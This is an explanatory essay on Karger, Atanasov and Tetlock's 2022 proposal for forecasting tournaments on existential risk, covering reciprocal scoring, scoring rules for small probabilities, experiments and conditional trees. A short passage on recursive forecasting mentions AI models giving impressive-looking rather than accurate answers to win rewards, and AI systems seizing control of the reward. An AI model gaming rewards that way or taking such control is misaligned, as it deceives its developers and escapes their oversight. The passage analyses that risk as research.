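# Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock on improving judgments of existential risk

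## Why existential risk is hard to forecast and what the paper proposes

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Anyone who sets priorities among such risks (engineered pandemics, nuclear war, artificial intelligence) relies on probability estimates that nobody can check for decades, if ever. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), by Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock, proposes a new kind of forecasting tournament to improve these estimates. In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for stated events and are scored on their accuracy. The proposed tournament would mainly score skilled forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgments, which would give them feedback within days.

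Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Atanasov a decision psychologist, and Tetlock a professor at the University of Pennsylvania known for his earlier forecasting tournaments. They posted a first version on SSRN, a working-paper repository, on 6 January 2022, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford issued the paper as a technical report dated 18 March. Members of Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation, paid for the work. According to the organisation's *Re-evaluating Prof. Philip Tetlock's forecasting work on existential risk*, its staff assessed the project in November 2020 and thought it quite likely to produce no usable tools, but recommended it because the possible gain was so large.

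Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock planned to run a tournament from early on. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, put $200,000 towards one in 2021, and another donor added $372,000. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) outlined the original design in the fund's payout report, *July 2021*. Specialists would choose ten long-run questions and twenty near-term indicators, forecasters would answer them all, and mixed teams would then compete to write the most persuasive explanations. The paper is a similar research plan. It contains no new experiment, and Karger and his colleagues call their figures for the plan's benefits guesswork.

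### How a forecasting tournament works

In a forecasting tournament, the organiser writes questions with a deadline and a clear test for the answer, collects a probability from each participant, lets participants revise as news arrives, and scores every forecast after the deadline. The best-known series ran for four years, funded by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US intelligence research agency. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) recounts how five university teams submitted daily probabilities on political and economic questions. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won, partly by identifying its most accurate participants, whom it called superforecasters, and having them work together. Most superforecasters were generalists. According to Ruhl's *How Policymakers Can Build a Better Doomsday Clock* (2022), they start from how often similar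 events happen, adjust their estimate often, and review their misses.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the project's average error on more than 400 questions was 25% to 70% lower than that of its comparison groups, one of which was a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. These figures come from the winning team, though IARPA ran the scoring. The choice of questions matters more for existential risk, because IARPA wanted events that its question writers thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening, such as the fall of the Assad regime in 2013. It avoided questions that everyone would get right, such as Tetlock and colleagues' example of whether a nuclear war will kill more than 100 million people tomorrow.

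### Why the usual method breaks down

People who study existential risk want to know about something close to that discarded example, but over a longer period. A forecast about 2070 cannot be scored until 2070, so forecasters cannot learn from it and organisers cannot use it to identify who forecasts well. Slow feedback may also make people careless. Karger and colleagues cite Tetlock's earlier finding that accuracy faded fastest among experts who reasoned from one big theory and made five-year forecasts in their own specialty. Tetlock thought this was because nobody would hold them to account soon.

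The organiser can instead ask questions that resolve next year, but then has to show that they bear on the distant outcome. Suppose the world is drifting towards a great-power war in the 2030s that will kill 600 million people. An ordinary tournament could track possible precursors very well, but this would help only if they really were precursors and pointed to something a government could do. The questions that matter most can't be resolved clearly in time, and those that can are often irrelevant, a problem Karger and colleagues call the trade-off between rigor and relevance.

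The small probabilities involved also make existential risk hard to forecast. People tend to overweight a tiny probability when a question draws their attention to it and to ignore it otherwise. Telling a good 0.1% forecast from a bad one requires a very large number of comparable events, and existential catastrophes are too rare to provide them. Tetlock and colleagues concede that nobody had tested whether superforecasting methods work for such risks, and that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the methods' benefit to shrink towards zero as events get rarer.

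Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, think the whole approach is misconceived. Let P(K) be the probability that a loss exceeds some threshold K. What a risk manager needs is the expected loss from outcomes beyond the threshold, which is

K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

The first term is the probability times the loss at the threshold. The second covers everything worse, and for pandemics and wars, where a few events account for most of the deaths, it can be far larger than the first. A forecaster could estimate P(K) very well and still tell a government little about how much it stands to lose. I think this objection applies to questions like "will a pandemic kill more than a million people?" and much less to extinction, where the number of people alive limits the immediate death toll. Karger and colleagues also partly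 address it, since they want forecasters to estimate a range of outcomes, such as the death tolls that have a 25%, 1% and 0.1% chance of being reached or exceeded. Tetlock and colleagues reply that protection against extreme events is expensive, so governments must choose among threats, and whoever chooses is making probability judgments whether or not they write them down.

A more modest objection is that the accuracy of forecasts falls to the level of chance at long range. Karger and colleagues partly accept this, but they argue that policymakers who can change course do not need to see fifty years ahead, and that a series of decent forecasts, each covering five to ten years, may be enough.

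### Gold and silver standards

The paper's central claim is that tournaments should add intersubjective metrics to objective ones. An objective metric, which Karger and colleagues call the gold standard, compares a forecast with what happened. An intersubjective metric, the silver standard, compares a person's prediction of other people's judgments with those judgments. They favour a version called reciprocal scoring, which rewards skilled forecasters on separate teams for predicting the other team's median forecast.

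The two kinds of score are meant to make up for each other's weaknesses. For the objective scores, organisers would assemble clusters of early-warning indicators. For example, experts in 2015 nominated three near-term signs for a scenario in which AI causes major dislocation in white-collar work by 2040. Each sign was supposed to correlate strongly with the outcome and weakly with the other two. For the intersubjective scores, forecasters would predict each other's views on the distant outcome and on questions that no event will ever settle, such as which explanation is most insightful.

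Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock treat silver-standard scores as credible only if they reduce noise (estimates that jump about over time, or scatter at random between people), reduce bias (estimates that lean systematically one way), or predict objective indicators. A group that has settled on the same wrong number will show very little noise, and bias in a forecast for 2070 is hard to measure without knowing what happens by then. The scores' credibility therefore depends mostly on whether they predict objective indicators, which for now means near-term ones.

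### The ten challenges

Karger and colleagues organise the plan around ten problems. Regrouped by subject, with the paper's numbering in brackets, they are:

- Questions and answers: balancing rigor against relevance (1), and finding near-term questions whose answers ought to change minds about the long run (2).
- Explanations and policy: getting explanations that make sense of the numbers (3), and turning both into advice on what to do now (4).
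- People: recruiting the right mix of talent (5), keeping it motivated over a long project (6), and training it, partly in simulated worlds, to handle probabilities below 1% (8).
- Measurement: choosing ways to elicit and score small probabilities (7), and comparing the results with outside benchmarks (9).
- Dangerous information: screening out questions that would help people who want to cause a catastrophe (10).

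Reciprocal scoring is the paper's main method for addressing the first four problems. Solving the remaining problems is closer to running an institution, and for these the paper mostly offers untested proposals.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock expect superforecasters to predict more accurately than specialists recruited for their knowledge of a risk. They expect specialists to be better at working out which early signs matter, but also to raise more false alarms about events that fit their theories and to be slower to notice events that don't. They give mixed teams an even chance of beating both groups. Some later evidence is more favorable to specialists. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) compared experts with non-experts on long-range questions. The experts did better on nuclear proliferation over every forecast period, but not clearly better on changes to national borders. The 2022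 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which followed the paper, had superforecasters and specialists work on the same questions.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest benchmarking the tournament's forecasts against prediction markets, statistical models and the published estimates of prominent experts, above all those in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Where the tournament's numbers differ sharply from an outsider's, participants should ask what each side knows that the other does not and, if possible, agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. This is sensible, but Ord's figures are themselves judgments that nobody has been able to score, so a gap between his figures and the tournament's does not show who is right.

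On information hazards, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock say it would be reckless to hold a contest on which pathogens someone could most efficiently edit to do maximum harm. In less clear cases, they take a position between people who resent any limit on inquiry and people who would veto research whenever a credible authority can tell a plausible story of misuse. They imagine two factions with identical values. One thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that destructive uses of new knowledge will develop faster than defences, and the other thinks the chance is 999 in 1,000. Both would switch sides at about 10 in 1,000, so they disagree only about facts, and predicting the judgments of a panel of trusted scientists might narrow the disagreement. The paper's working rule is to slow down when top scientists signal danger, as the three thought was happening with engineered pandemics, and otherwise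 to proceed at full speed. This rule gives little guidance where top scientists disagree, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock admit that they lack expertise in the fields concerned.

### Scoring very small probabilities

A proper scoring rule is a formula under which forecasters expect their best score by reporting their true probability. The obvious formula fails this test. If the score were simply the probability that a forecaster had put on whatever happened, someone who believed an event 70% likely would do best to say 100%. Two formulas that pass are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. With f as the probability given to the outcome that occurred, the paper writes them as

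Brier = 2(1 − f)², from 0 (best) to 2 (worst)

Log = ln(f), from 0 (best) to minus infinity (worst)

The IARPA tournaments graded forecasts with the Brier score. Karger and colleagues want to switch to the log score because the two rules differ in how they grade forecasts of rare events, such as when one person says 1% and another says 0.1%.

| Forecast | Brier, event occurs | Log, event occurs | Brier, no event | Log, no event |
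|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.960 | −4.61 | 0.0002 | −0.010 |
| 0.1% | 1.996 | −6.91 | 0.000002 | −0.001 |

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and the event occurs. Their Brier scores differ by 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 2, while their log scores differ by 2.3. A forecaster who calls an event impossible and is wrong gets a Brier penalty of 2, which they can recover from, but an infinite penalty under the log score.

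The Brier score also behaves oddly for very unlikely events, because it can favour a forecast of zero over a small overestimate. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) consider an event with a true probability of 0.1%, roughly one model's estimate for a sizeable earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before the 2009 disaster. On average, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score than any forecast above 0.2%, so someone who ruled the earthquake out would rank above someone who said 0.3%.

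The log score does not solve the shortage of events, however. Usually no event occurs, and the 0.1% forecaster then leads by only 0.009. Someone who forecasts 0.1% for everything will gain that small lead each year until one of the events occurs. If extinction occurred, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

### Should underestimates cost more?

Karger and colleagues report that some scholars want to drop proper scoring for existential risks. These scholars argue that underestimating a catastrophe is far worse than overestimating it, and that scores should reflect that. Karger and colleagues disagree because they think skewed rules would confuse forecasters and eventually make the field lose its credibility. In their view, policymakers should get unbiased forecasts first and then apply their values when deciding how cautious to be. If policymakers ignore any risk below 1%, they say,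 researchers should educate the policymakers rather than adjust the forecasts.

Tetlock and colleagues use false alarms to illustrate the same division of labour between forecasters and governments. In their illustrative figures, a government that wants to catch half of the real threats must accept false alarms in 16% of harmless cases if it listens to superforecasters, and in 31% if it listens to ordinary forecasters. Better forecasting reduces the false alarms needed to catch a given share of threats, and the government decides what share to aim for.

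*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) supports Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock on this point, explaining that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes the score improper. If a tournament counts errors ten times as heavily when the catastrophe happens, a forecaster who believes the chance is p does best to report 10p / (10p + 1 − p), which turns an honest 1% into about 9%. Anyone who knew the weight could undo the distortion, but only if every forecaster had exaggerated by exactly the right amount. Judging forecasters only on the disasters that occur also rewards exaggeration. In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a forecaster with a large, deliberate upward bias had about ten times the squared error of an ideal forecaster over all cases (6.96 against 0.67), but a lower error on the most extreme 5% (1.61 against 2.12).

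The choice is a little less stark than Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest. They describe proper rules as treating over- and underestimates symmetrically, which is true of the Brier score but not of the log score they recommend. If the true chance is 0.1%, forecasts of zero and 0.2% miss by the same distance, but only the forecast of zero risks an infinite penalty. Lerch and colleagues also describe weighted rules that emphasize extreme outcomes and remain proper, provided forecasters supply a full distribution. In the simulation, the ideal forecaster ranked first again under these rules, but they were generally no better than the ordinary log score at telling good forecasts from bad.

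## How reciprocal scoring works and how far it has been tested

In reciprocal scoring, an organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records, randomly divides them into two teams that cannot talk to each other, and gives both teams the same questions. Team members share what they find, and each submits a forecast. The organiser then pays forecasters more the closer their own number is to the other team's median, squaring the distance so that one large miss reduces the payment more than several small ones.

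*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) set out the method and tested it in two experiments, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock reused the theory a few months later. The idea goes back at least to 1936, when Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper beauty contest in which entrants win by picking the faces that other entrants will pick. In Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, people give their own answer and predict everyone else's, and they are rewarded for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The most similar method is output agreement, in which two people do the same task separately and earn more the closer their answers are. In the ESP game, for example, two players see the same picture and score when they type the same word. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) classifies reciprocal scoring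 as output agreement played by groups.

The ESP game has produced labels for more than 100 million images, but it discourages players from using specialist knowledge. Waggoner and Chen (2014) point out in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* that a player who recognises a woodcock does better to type "bird", because the other player may not know what a woodcock is. Much of the theory of reciprocal scoring is about whether forecasters will also hold back knowledge that others may lack.

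### Anna, Bob and Charlie

Karger, Monrad and colleagues start with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize if all three give the same answer, and nothing otherwise.

A set of answers is an equilibrium if nobody can gain by changing only their own. This game has three equilibria, in which everyone says 0, everyone says 100 million, or everyone says 500 million. In each case, anyone who gives a different answer loses the prize. The organiser wants everyone to say 500 million but can't ask for it, because the organiser doesn't know that careful work leads to that answer.

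Some further assumptions remove the two bad equilibria. Suppose that Anna works hard whatever the others do, and that Bob and Charlie know the group contains someone like her, though not necessarily who. Suppose also that the prize is worth the effort, and that everyone expects careful forecasters to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by working hard too. Karger, Monrad and colleagues add that one such forecaster is enough for a group of any size.

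That last claim depends on the all-or-nothing prize. In the version they propose for real tournaments, forecasters try to predict the other team's median, and one forecaster like Anna on a team of twelve barely moves her team's median. If her eleven teammates all say 0, the median is 0, and the lazy equilibrium returns. The practical version therefore works only if most forecasters are like Anna, or at least believe that most of the others are.

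### Reasons to misreport

Karger, Monrad and colleagues list four reasons why a forecaster might still depart from the honest answer, and suggest remedies for each.

- **Expected bias.** A forecaster who thinks the other team is too relaxed about pandemics will lower her own number to match. The remedy is to recruit superforecasters, whose records give nobody much reason to expect a bias in a particular direction.
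- **Private information.** A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language will ignore it if she thinks the other team has missed it. The remedy is large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.
- **Laziness.** Organisers can choose people who value their reputation for rigour, require visible contributions to team discussions, and hold contests within each team for the best written reasoning.
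- **Collusion.** Two friends on opposite teams could agree on a number and skip the work. Organisers can keep membership anonymous, monitor the discussions, use more than two teams, or score people against randomly chosen members of other teams.

The calculation for private information is too optimistic. Fifty people who use the same search engines and read the same newspapers do not have independent chances of finding an obscure article. Even if one opponent finds it, that person also has to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

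Scott Alexander discussed the method in *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021), two weeks after the paper's date. He was less troubled that the scoring rule makes people ignore private information, because he thought this resembled a ban on insider trading. But insider trading rules exist to keep markets fair, whereas a tournament on existential risk benefits from any information forecasters have. Alexander also doubted that the safeguards against collusion would stop a dedicated cheater, though he noted that people can in theory cheat in any tournament and that most tournaments get by anyway.

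### When forecasters share a starting point

The technical appendix to the 2022 paper gives a more general argument for honesty. Each forecaster chooses an amount of effort e, at a cost C(e), and receives evidence about the true value θ. The evidence is right on average and has variance 1/e, so more effort makes it more precise. The forecaster then reports a number f and gets the payoff

U = −a(f − θ)² − p(f − F)² − C(e)

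where F is the average of everyone's reports, a measures how much the forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake, and p is the prize for matching the others. (In practice the organiser uses the median, so that a few wild answers do not distort the target.) The report that maximises this payoff is a weighted average:

f = (1 − r) × (best estimate of θ) + r × (expected value of F), with r = p / (a + p)

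Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock conclude that forecasters will report what their own evidence indicates, and that a bigger prize will make them work harder. Both conclusions rest on the assumption that forecasters start with a flat prior, meaning that they consider every possible value of θ equally likely before looking at any evidence. If a forecaster's evidence then points to 10%, her best estimate of the truth is 10%. She also expects the others' evidence to average 10%, because everyone's evidence centres on the truth. Both parts of the weighted average are therefore 10%, so she reports 10%.

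Real forecasters usually start with a prior estimate. Suppose they all start with the same one, m, and know that they do. Let x be the value that a forecaster's private evidence points to. Her honest estimate is (1 − b)m + bx, where b is the weight she would honestly give x. To find the equilibrium, suppose that everyone reports (1 − k)m + kx for some weight k.

1. In a large group the errors in private evidence cancel out, so the average report is F = (1 − k)m + kθ.
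2. A forecaster does not know θ and has to use her honest estimate of it, so the weight on x in her expectation of F is kb.
3. The weight on x in her best report is therefore (1 − r)b + rkb.
4. In equilibrium this equals k, which gives k = (1 − r)b / (1 − rb).

With a flat prior, b is 1, so k is also 1 and everyone reports honestly. For any smaller b, a prize for matching others pushes k below b. The table shows the case where the shared starting estimate is 1%, a forecaster's private evidence points to 10%, and b is 0.5.

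| Weight on matching others (r) | Weight on private evidence (k) | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 4.0% |
| 0.8 | 1/6 | 2.5% |
| 0.95 | 1/21 | 1.4% |

At r = 0.8, a forecaster who believes the probability is 5.5% reports 2.5%. These figures treat probabilities as ordinary numbers on a line. If the scoring measured distance in log odds, which suits small probabilities better, the honest report would be about 3.2% and the strategic one about 1.5%, a similar proportional drop.

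The shared starting point can also reverse the prize's effect on effort. In this model, the prize multiplies the value to a forecaster of slightly more precise evidence by (1 − r)/(1 − rb)². When r = 0.8, that factor is 5 with a flat prior, so the prize makes research much more worthwhile. With b = 0.5, the factor is 0.56, so research is less worthwhile than it would be without the prize.

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, found this effect in a model of people who want their actions to fit both the state of the economy and one another's actions. They derived the same weight on private evidence and proved that no other equilibrium exists. Each person rationally relies on public information because everyone else has seen it too, which makes private research less worthwhile. They also observe that errors in private evidence cancel out across a large group, while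 an error in public information stays in the average however many people take part. An organiser who plans to use the group's median would therefore want forecasters to rely on their private evidence more than an honest individual would, but reciprocal scoring encourages them to rely on it less.

Waggoner and Chen analyse the extreme case, in which two players care only about agreeing. Reporting common knowledge is then an equilibrium, but honestly reporting private evidence is not generally one. When the score is squared distance, as in reciprocal scoring, players who start with honest answers and keep switching to their best reply to each other end up reporting only common knowledge. Waggoner and Chen also prove that no scheme without a check against reality, whatever its payment formula, can guarantee anything better unless its designer assumes something about who knows what, and that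 practically all such schemes have equilibria in which the answers carry no information.

How much this matters depends on r and b, which nobody has measured for existential risk. There are reasons to expect a small b. Direct evidence about extinction is scarce, and most people in the field know the same few published estimates. Superforecasters are also known for starting from how often similar events have happened, so one superforecaster can often guess where another began. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock see part of the problem, and write in a footnote that "the unknowability of priors is critical". But they also want participants to compare their forecasts with well-known outside estimates, which would make everyone's starting point easier to guess.

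In *Better scoring rules*, Nuño Sempere objects more simply that the method resembles a Keynesian beauty contest, so it rewards people for predicting which opinion will be mainstream among forecasters. Sempere proposes two replacements, Amplified Oracle and Amplify a Bayesian, and describes the second as more speculative. Alexander similarly warns that good forecasters who expect bad answers from weak ones will copy the bad answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues had already replied that the method uses only elite forecasters who know that the others are elite, so the mainstream opinion should be the most accurate one available. This answers Alexander's worry about weak forecasters well, but it does less to address the shared-prior problem, which arises even when all the forecasters are excellent and know that the others are too.

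### The accuracy experiment

In June 2021 Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested whether people forecast less accurately when they try to match other forecasters than when they try to predict what will happen. They recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, an online survey service, and kept 1,284 after removing those who rushed, failed comprehension checks or gave logically impossible answers. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, among them new Covid cases in India, the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity they gave a best guess and four other values spanning the 5th to the 95th percentile.

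The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The Brier group competed for $100 prizes based on how close their forecasts were to the actual outcomes. The reciprocal group competed for the same prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of 17 superforecasters. The control group entered a lottery in which accuracy did not affect their chances of winning. The table gives each group's errors on a standardized scale where the control group's mean is zero and lower is better.

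| Group | Best guess, median error | Best guess, mean error | All five values, median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | 0.00 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal | −0.52 | −0.12 | −0.51 |
| Brier | −0.53 | −0.18 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.83 | −0.82 |

The reciprocal and Brier groups were almost identical on the main measure, the median error of their best guesses, and both clearly beat the control group. The p-value for the difference between the two was 0.40, which is not evidence that they were equal. On mean errors, the reciprocal group improved on the control group by only two thirds as much as the Brier group did. The reciprocal group worked about as hard as the Brier group, spending a median of 44 minutes on the survey, compared with 41 for the Brier group and 37 for the control group.

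The Brier group did better on the measure that used all five values (p = 0.03). This may be due to the measure itself rather than a weakness in reciprocal scoring. The measure adds up the squared distances between each of the five values and the outcome. A forecaster minimises that sum, on average, by giving the same central number five times, so the measure favours narrow ranges whether or not the forecaster has good grounds for confidence. The Brier group's instructions included an example in which a narrower range earned a better score, and the group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and the same width on the other two.

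The larger limitation is that this was not a test of two teams predicting each other. According to the methods section, the superforecasters worked under the same rules as the Brier group, so their incentive was to predict reality. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* also notes that the experiment used a separate panel as the target. Participants were aiming at people who were themselves aiming at the truth, on questions that resolved within a month and had plenty of public data, and under those conditions it is unsurprising that the honest answer did well. The instructions also told the reciprocal group that being as accurate as possible was the best way to win, so the experiment could not show whether forecasters would have reached that conclusion themselves. (Confusingly, the same instructions said that the superforecasters' scores would depend on matching other superforecasters,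 which contradicts the methods section.)

### The Covid tournament

In the summer of 2020, Karger, Monrad and colleagues had two teams predict each other's forecasts. About two dozen forecasters with excellent records spent two weeks forecasting total US Covid deaths in 2020 and 2021, both as things stood and if the government immediately imposed each of 13 policies. The policies were 11 single measures, such as a mask mandate or a ban on indoor dining, and two bundles of measures. For the first four days, the forecasters worked without seeing anyone else's forecasts.

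The two teams ranked the policies similarly by lives saved in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Both the researchers and Alexander found this encouraging. It shows that the method can produce stable answers to a question that events will never resolve. It is weak evidence that the answers were right, because the forecasters were paid for agreement and both teams could read the same epidemiological models and news reports.

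The forecasts of total deaths could be checked against official counts, and they were poor. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, while the official count was about 379,000, between the forecasters' 75th and 95th percentiles. For 2021 the median was about 110,000 and the 95th percentile was 300,000, but the count for that year had reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September. The ranking of policies could still be correct, since a group can misjudge the size of an epidemic and still be right that masks help more than closing universities. But the two teams' forecasts of lives saved came from subtracting one forecast death toll from another, and both tolls started from a baseline that was far too low.

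Karger, Monrad and colleagues compared the forecasters' ranking with later research. The forecasters expected a ban on only large gatherings to do little, and a study of European regions that Monrad co-wrote found the same. They rated a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single measure, but several later studies found only weak support for such orders. Karger's team suggests that its hypothetical order was stricter than most real American ones. Alexander compared the ranking with a different study and thought the ranking was "basically okay", but added that a close match would not have impressed him much, because a forecaster could get one by finding the best paper on the subject and reporting its results, as Alexander had done himself.

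An anonymous survey after the tournament gives the most direct evidence on honesty. Of the 19 people who completed it, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs and seven said they sometimes had not. Those seven put the average gap between belief and report at 15%. The most common reason for misreporting, chosen by seven people, was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's median even if it was inaccurate. Four expected the other team to be biased, and three thought they knew something the other team did not. This is close to what the shared-prior argument predicts, and it occurred among elite forecasters working on a question with abundant data. A gap of 15% is small next to the disagreements among experts on existential risk. But forecasters had much more evidence about Covid deaths in August 2020 than anyone has about extinction, so they had less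 need to rely on a common starting point.

### Finding good forecasters and other routes to quick feedback

Reciprocal scoring needs forecasters whose skill everyone accepts, and the usual way to find them is a tournament that takes months. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, from a team led by Mark Himmelstein, presents a one-hour assessment that explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy across a wide range of questions. An earlier version was better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best, which would limit its use here, since reciprocal scoring depends on the best. Helmer (2024), in *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters*, asks people to predict what the average forecaster and a superforecaster would say, and examines whether skill at this reveals forecasting talent. A quick test of either kind would make recruitment cheaper, but it would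 measure skill on questions that resolve soon, so organisers would still have to assume that the skill carries over to distant ones.

Another way to get quick feedback is to have forecasters predict their own later forecasts. In 2021, Alexander described a version for prediction markets. Traders in 2095 would bet on what will be true in 2100, traders in 2090 would bet on the 2095 market's price, and so on back to the present, so that nobody has to tie up money for more than five years.

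*Recursive forecasting* (Arun, 2026) proposes a similar chain for AI models. The concern is that developers train models by rewarding them soon after each answer, so a model asked about the distant future may give an answer that looks impressive now instead of an accurate one. In Arun's example, developers want an August forecast of a November election. In August they ask the model what it will predict in September about its October forecast, and in September they reward it if it was right. They repeat this in September and October, and in November they score the last forecast against the result.

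Unlike reciprocal scoring, the chain ends in a check against reality and gives forecasters no reason to discard private information, because the later forecaster will normally know everything the earlier one did and more. But if each forecast leans the same way and the model expects this, the bias can build up along the chain. Arun calculates that in one simple case the bias grows linearly under the Brier score and exponentially under the log score, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock prefer for rare events. Training on the errors at each step should correct some of this bias.

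The final check is also hard to keep for existential risks. Arun notes that if AI systems might seize control of the reward before the chain ends, the model has an incentive to give whatever answers those systems would reward. Arun therefore recommends using the method mainly for events that resolve well before any such takeover.

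## Scoring questions, explanations and policies

Karger and colleagues propose four uses for reciprocal scoring: forecasting distant outcomes, choosing near-term questions, judging explanations and comparing policies. Each would build on the one before, so the teams comparing policies would start with the best questions, forecasts and explanations from earlier rounds.

### Shadowing

Karger and colleagues propose a method they call shadowing. Whenever organisers ask for a forecast that they cannot score for years, they would also ask forecasters to predict the other team's median answer.

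Participants may complain that they are being asked the same question twice. Asking for both forecasts lets organisers compare the two kinds of score on questions that resolve soon, and so judge how far to trust the reciprocal score on questions that don't. The June 2021 experiment found similar accuracy under the two kinds of incentive, but all its questions resolved within a month. For longer periods, Karger and colleagues planned to test whether reciprocal forecasts from 2022 would predict the ordinary forecasts made in 2023 or 2024.

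Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also predict that accuracy will fall more slowly over longer time horizons when forecasters predict each other's forecasts, because quick scores will keep people careful. Nobody has tested this. Even if they are right about carefulness, quick scores only measure how well people understand other forecasters, so two teams that make the same mistake about 2040 could both score very well.

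### Conditional trees

A conditional tree starts from a distant outcome, such as nuclear war, and works back to near-term events that would change its probability. Teams would practise asking good questions in games such as Battleship, then build trees for real risks. A panel of superforecasters would estimate the probabilities on every branch, and the organiser would use them to calculate an Evidence Ratio for each question:

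Evidence Ratio = |mean P(X given A) − mean P(X given not A)| / (ε + average standard deviation)

X is the distant outcome and A is the near-term event. The means are taken across forecasters, the standard deviation measures how much forecasters disagree within each branch, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A question gets a high ratio if its two answers lead to very different forecasts and forecasters largely agree on what each answer implies.

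Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two invented question trees for existential catastrophe from AI by 2070. The first question is whether AI will score above 70% on APPS, a set of programming problems, by 2030 in one tree, and whether the Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series in the other. The next question in both trees is whether annual global economic growth will exceed 15% by 2045.

| | AI above 70% | AI below 70% | Red Sox win or lose |
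|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of growth above 15% | 45% | 10% | 15% |
| Catastrophe if growth is above 15% | 20% | 5% | 15% |
| Catastrophe if growth is below 15% | 8% | 1% | 8% |
| Catastrophe overall | 13.4% | 1.4% | 9.05% |

The overall figure for strong AI is 0.45 × 20% + 0.55 × 8% = 13.4%, and the other overall figures are calculated the same way. The coding question separates the forecasts by 12 percentage points. If the standard deviations were 6 points on the strong-AI branch and 2 on the other, their average would be 4 and the Evidence Ratio would be 12 / 4 = 3. The baseball question has a ratio of zero.

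The ratio ignores how likely the event is, though Karger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that likelihood matters. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of nuclear extinction, but they put its chance below 1 in 100,000. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more likely but would barely raise the risk. Karger and colleagues advise teams to look for questions between these extremes, but a team that wants to maximise the ratio has no reason to follow this advice.

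The ratio also rises when forecasters agree, whether or not the evidence warrants agreement. A panel whose members share a mistaken theory will have small standard deviations and a high ratio. The ratio can also be low for a good question when forecasters start with very different estimates. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 0.1% if the event doesn't happen and 0.3% if it does, while another says 10% and 30%. Both think the event triples the risk, but the ratio is only about 1 because their original disagreement is included in the denominator.

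The answer to the coding question is almost certainly already yes. When *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) introduced the benchmark, models such as GPT-Neo solved just over 5% of its introductory problems. A survey, *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), lists a GPT-4 method at 61.5% overall, though *CODESIM* (2025) reports only 22% for a different one. Models have since become much stronger. According to the *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro reached gold-medal level in five university programming contests from late 2025, including the world finals. A model that good should easily pass 70% on APPS, where most problems are below competition level. (The tree does not specify whether 70% means problems solved or individual tests passed. APPS's creators reported both, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains.)

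Taken literally, the tree implies that a forecaster who began at 7.4%, the average of the two branches, should now be at 13.4%. But forecasters could reasonably decide that the benchmark was easier, and less informative about AI's dangers, than they had thought. A conditional forecast is what someone expects to conclude if an event happens, and they may conclude something else when it does.

### The 2024 test

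In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), including Karger and Tetlock, tried the method on AI risk. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining, by 2100. They then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would most change that probability, usually by 2030, 2050 and 2070. Staff turned the answers into 75 questions with detailed resolution criteria.

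The researchers replaced the Evidence Ratio with a measure called value of information. If an answer moves someone's probability of extinction from p to q, the size of the move is

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Value of information is the average of D over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is. McCaslin and colleagues then express it as a percentage of the maximum possible for that person, which is the value of learning outright whether extinction will happen.

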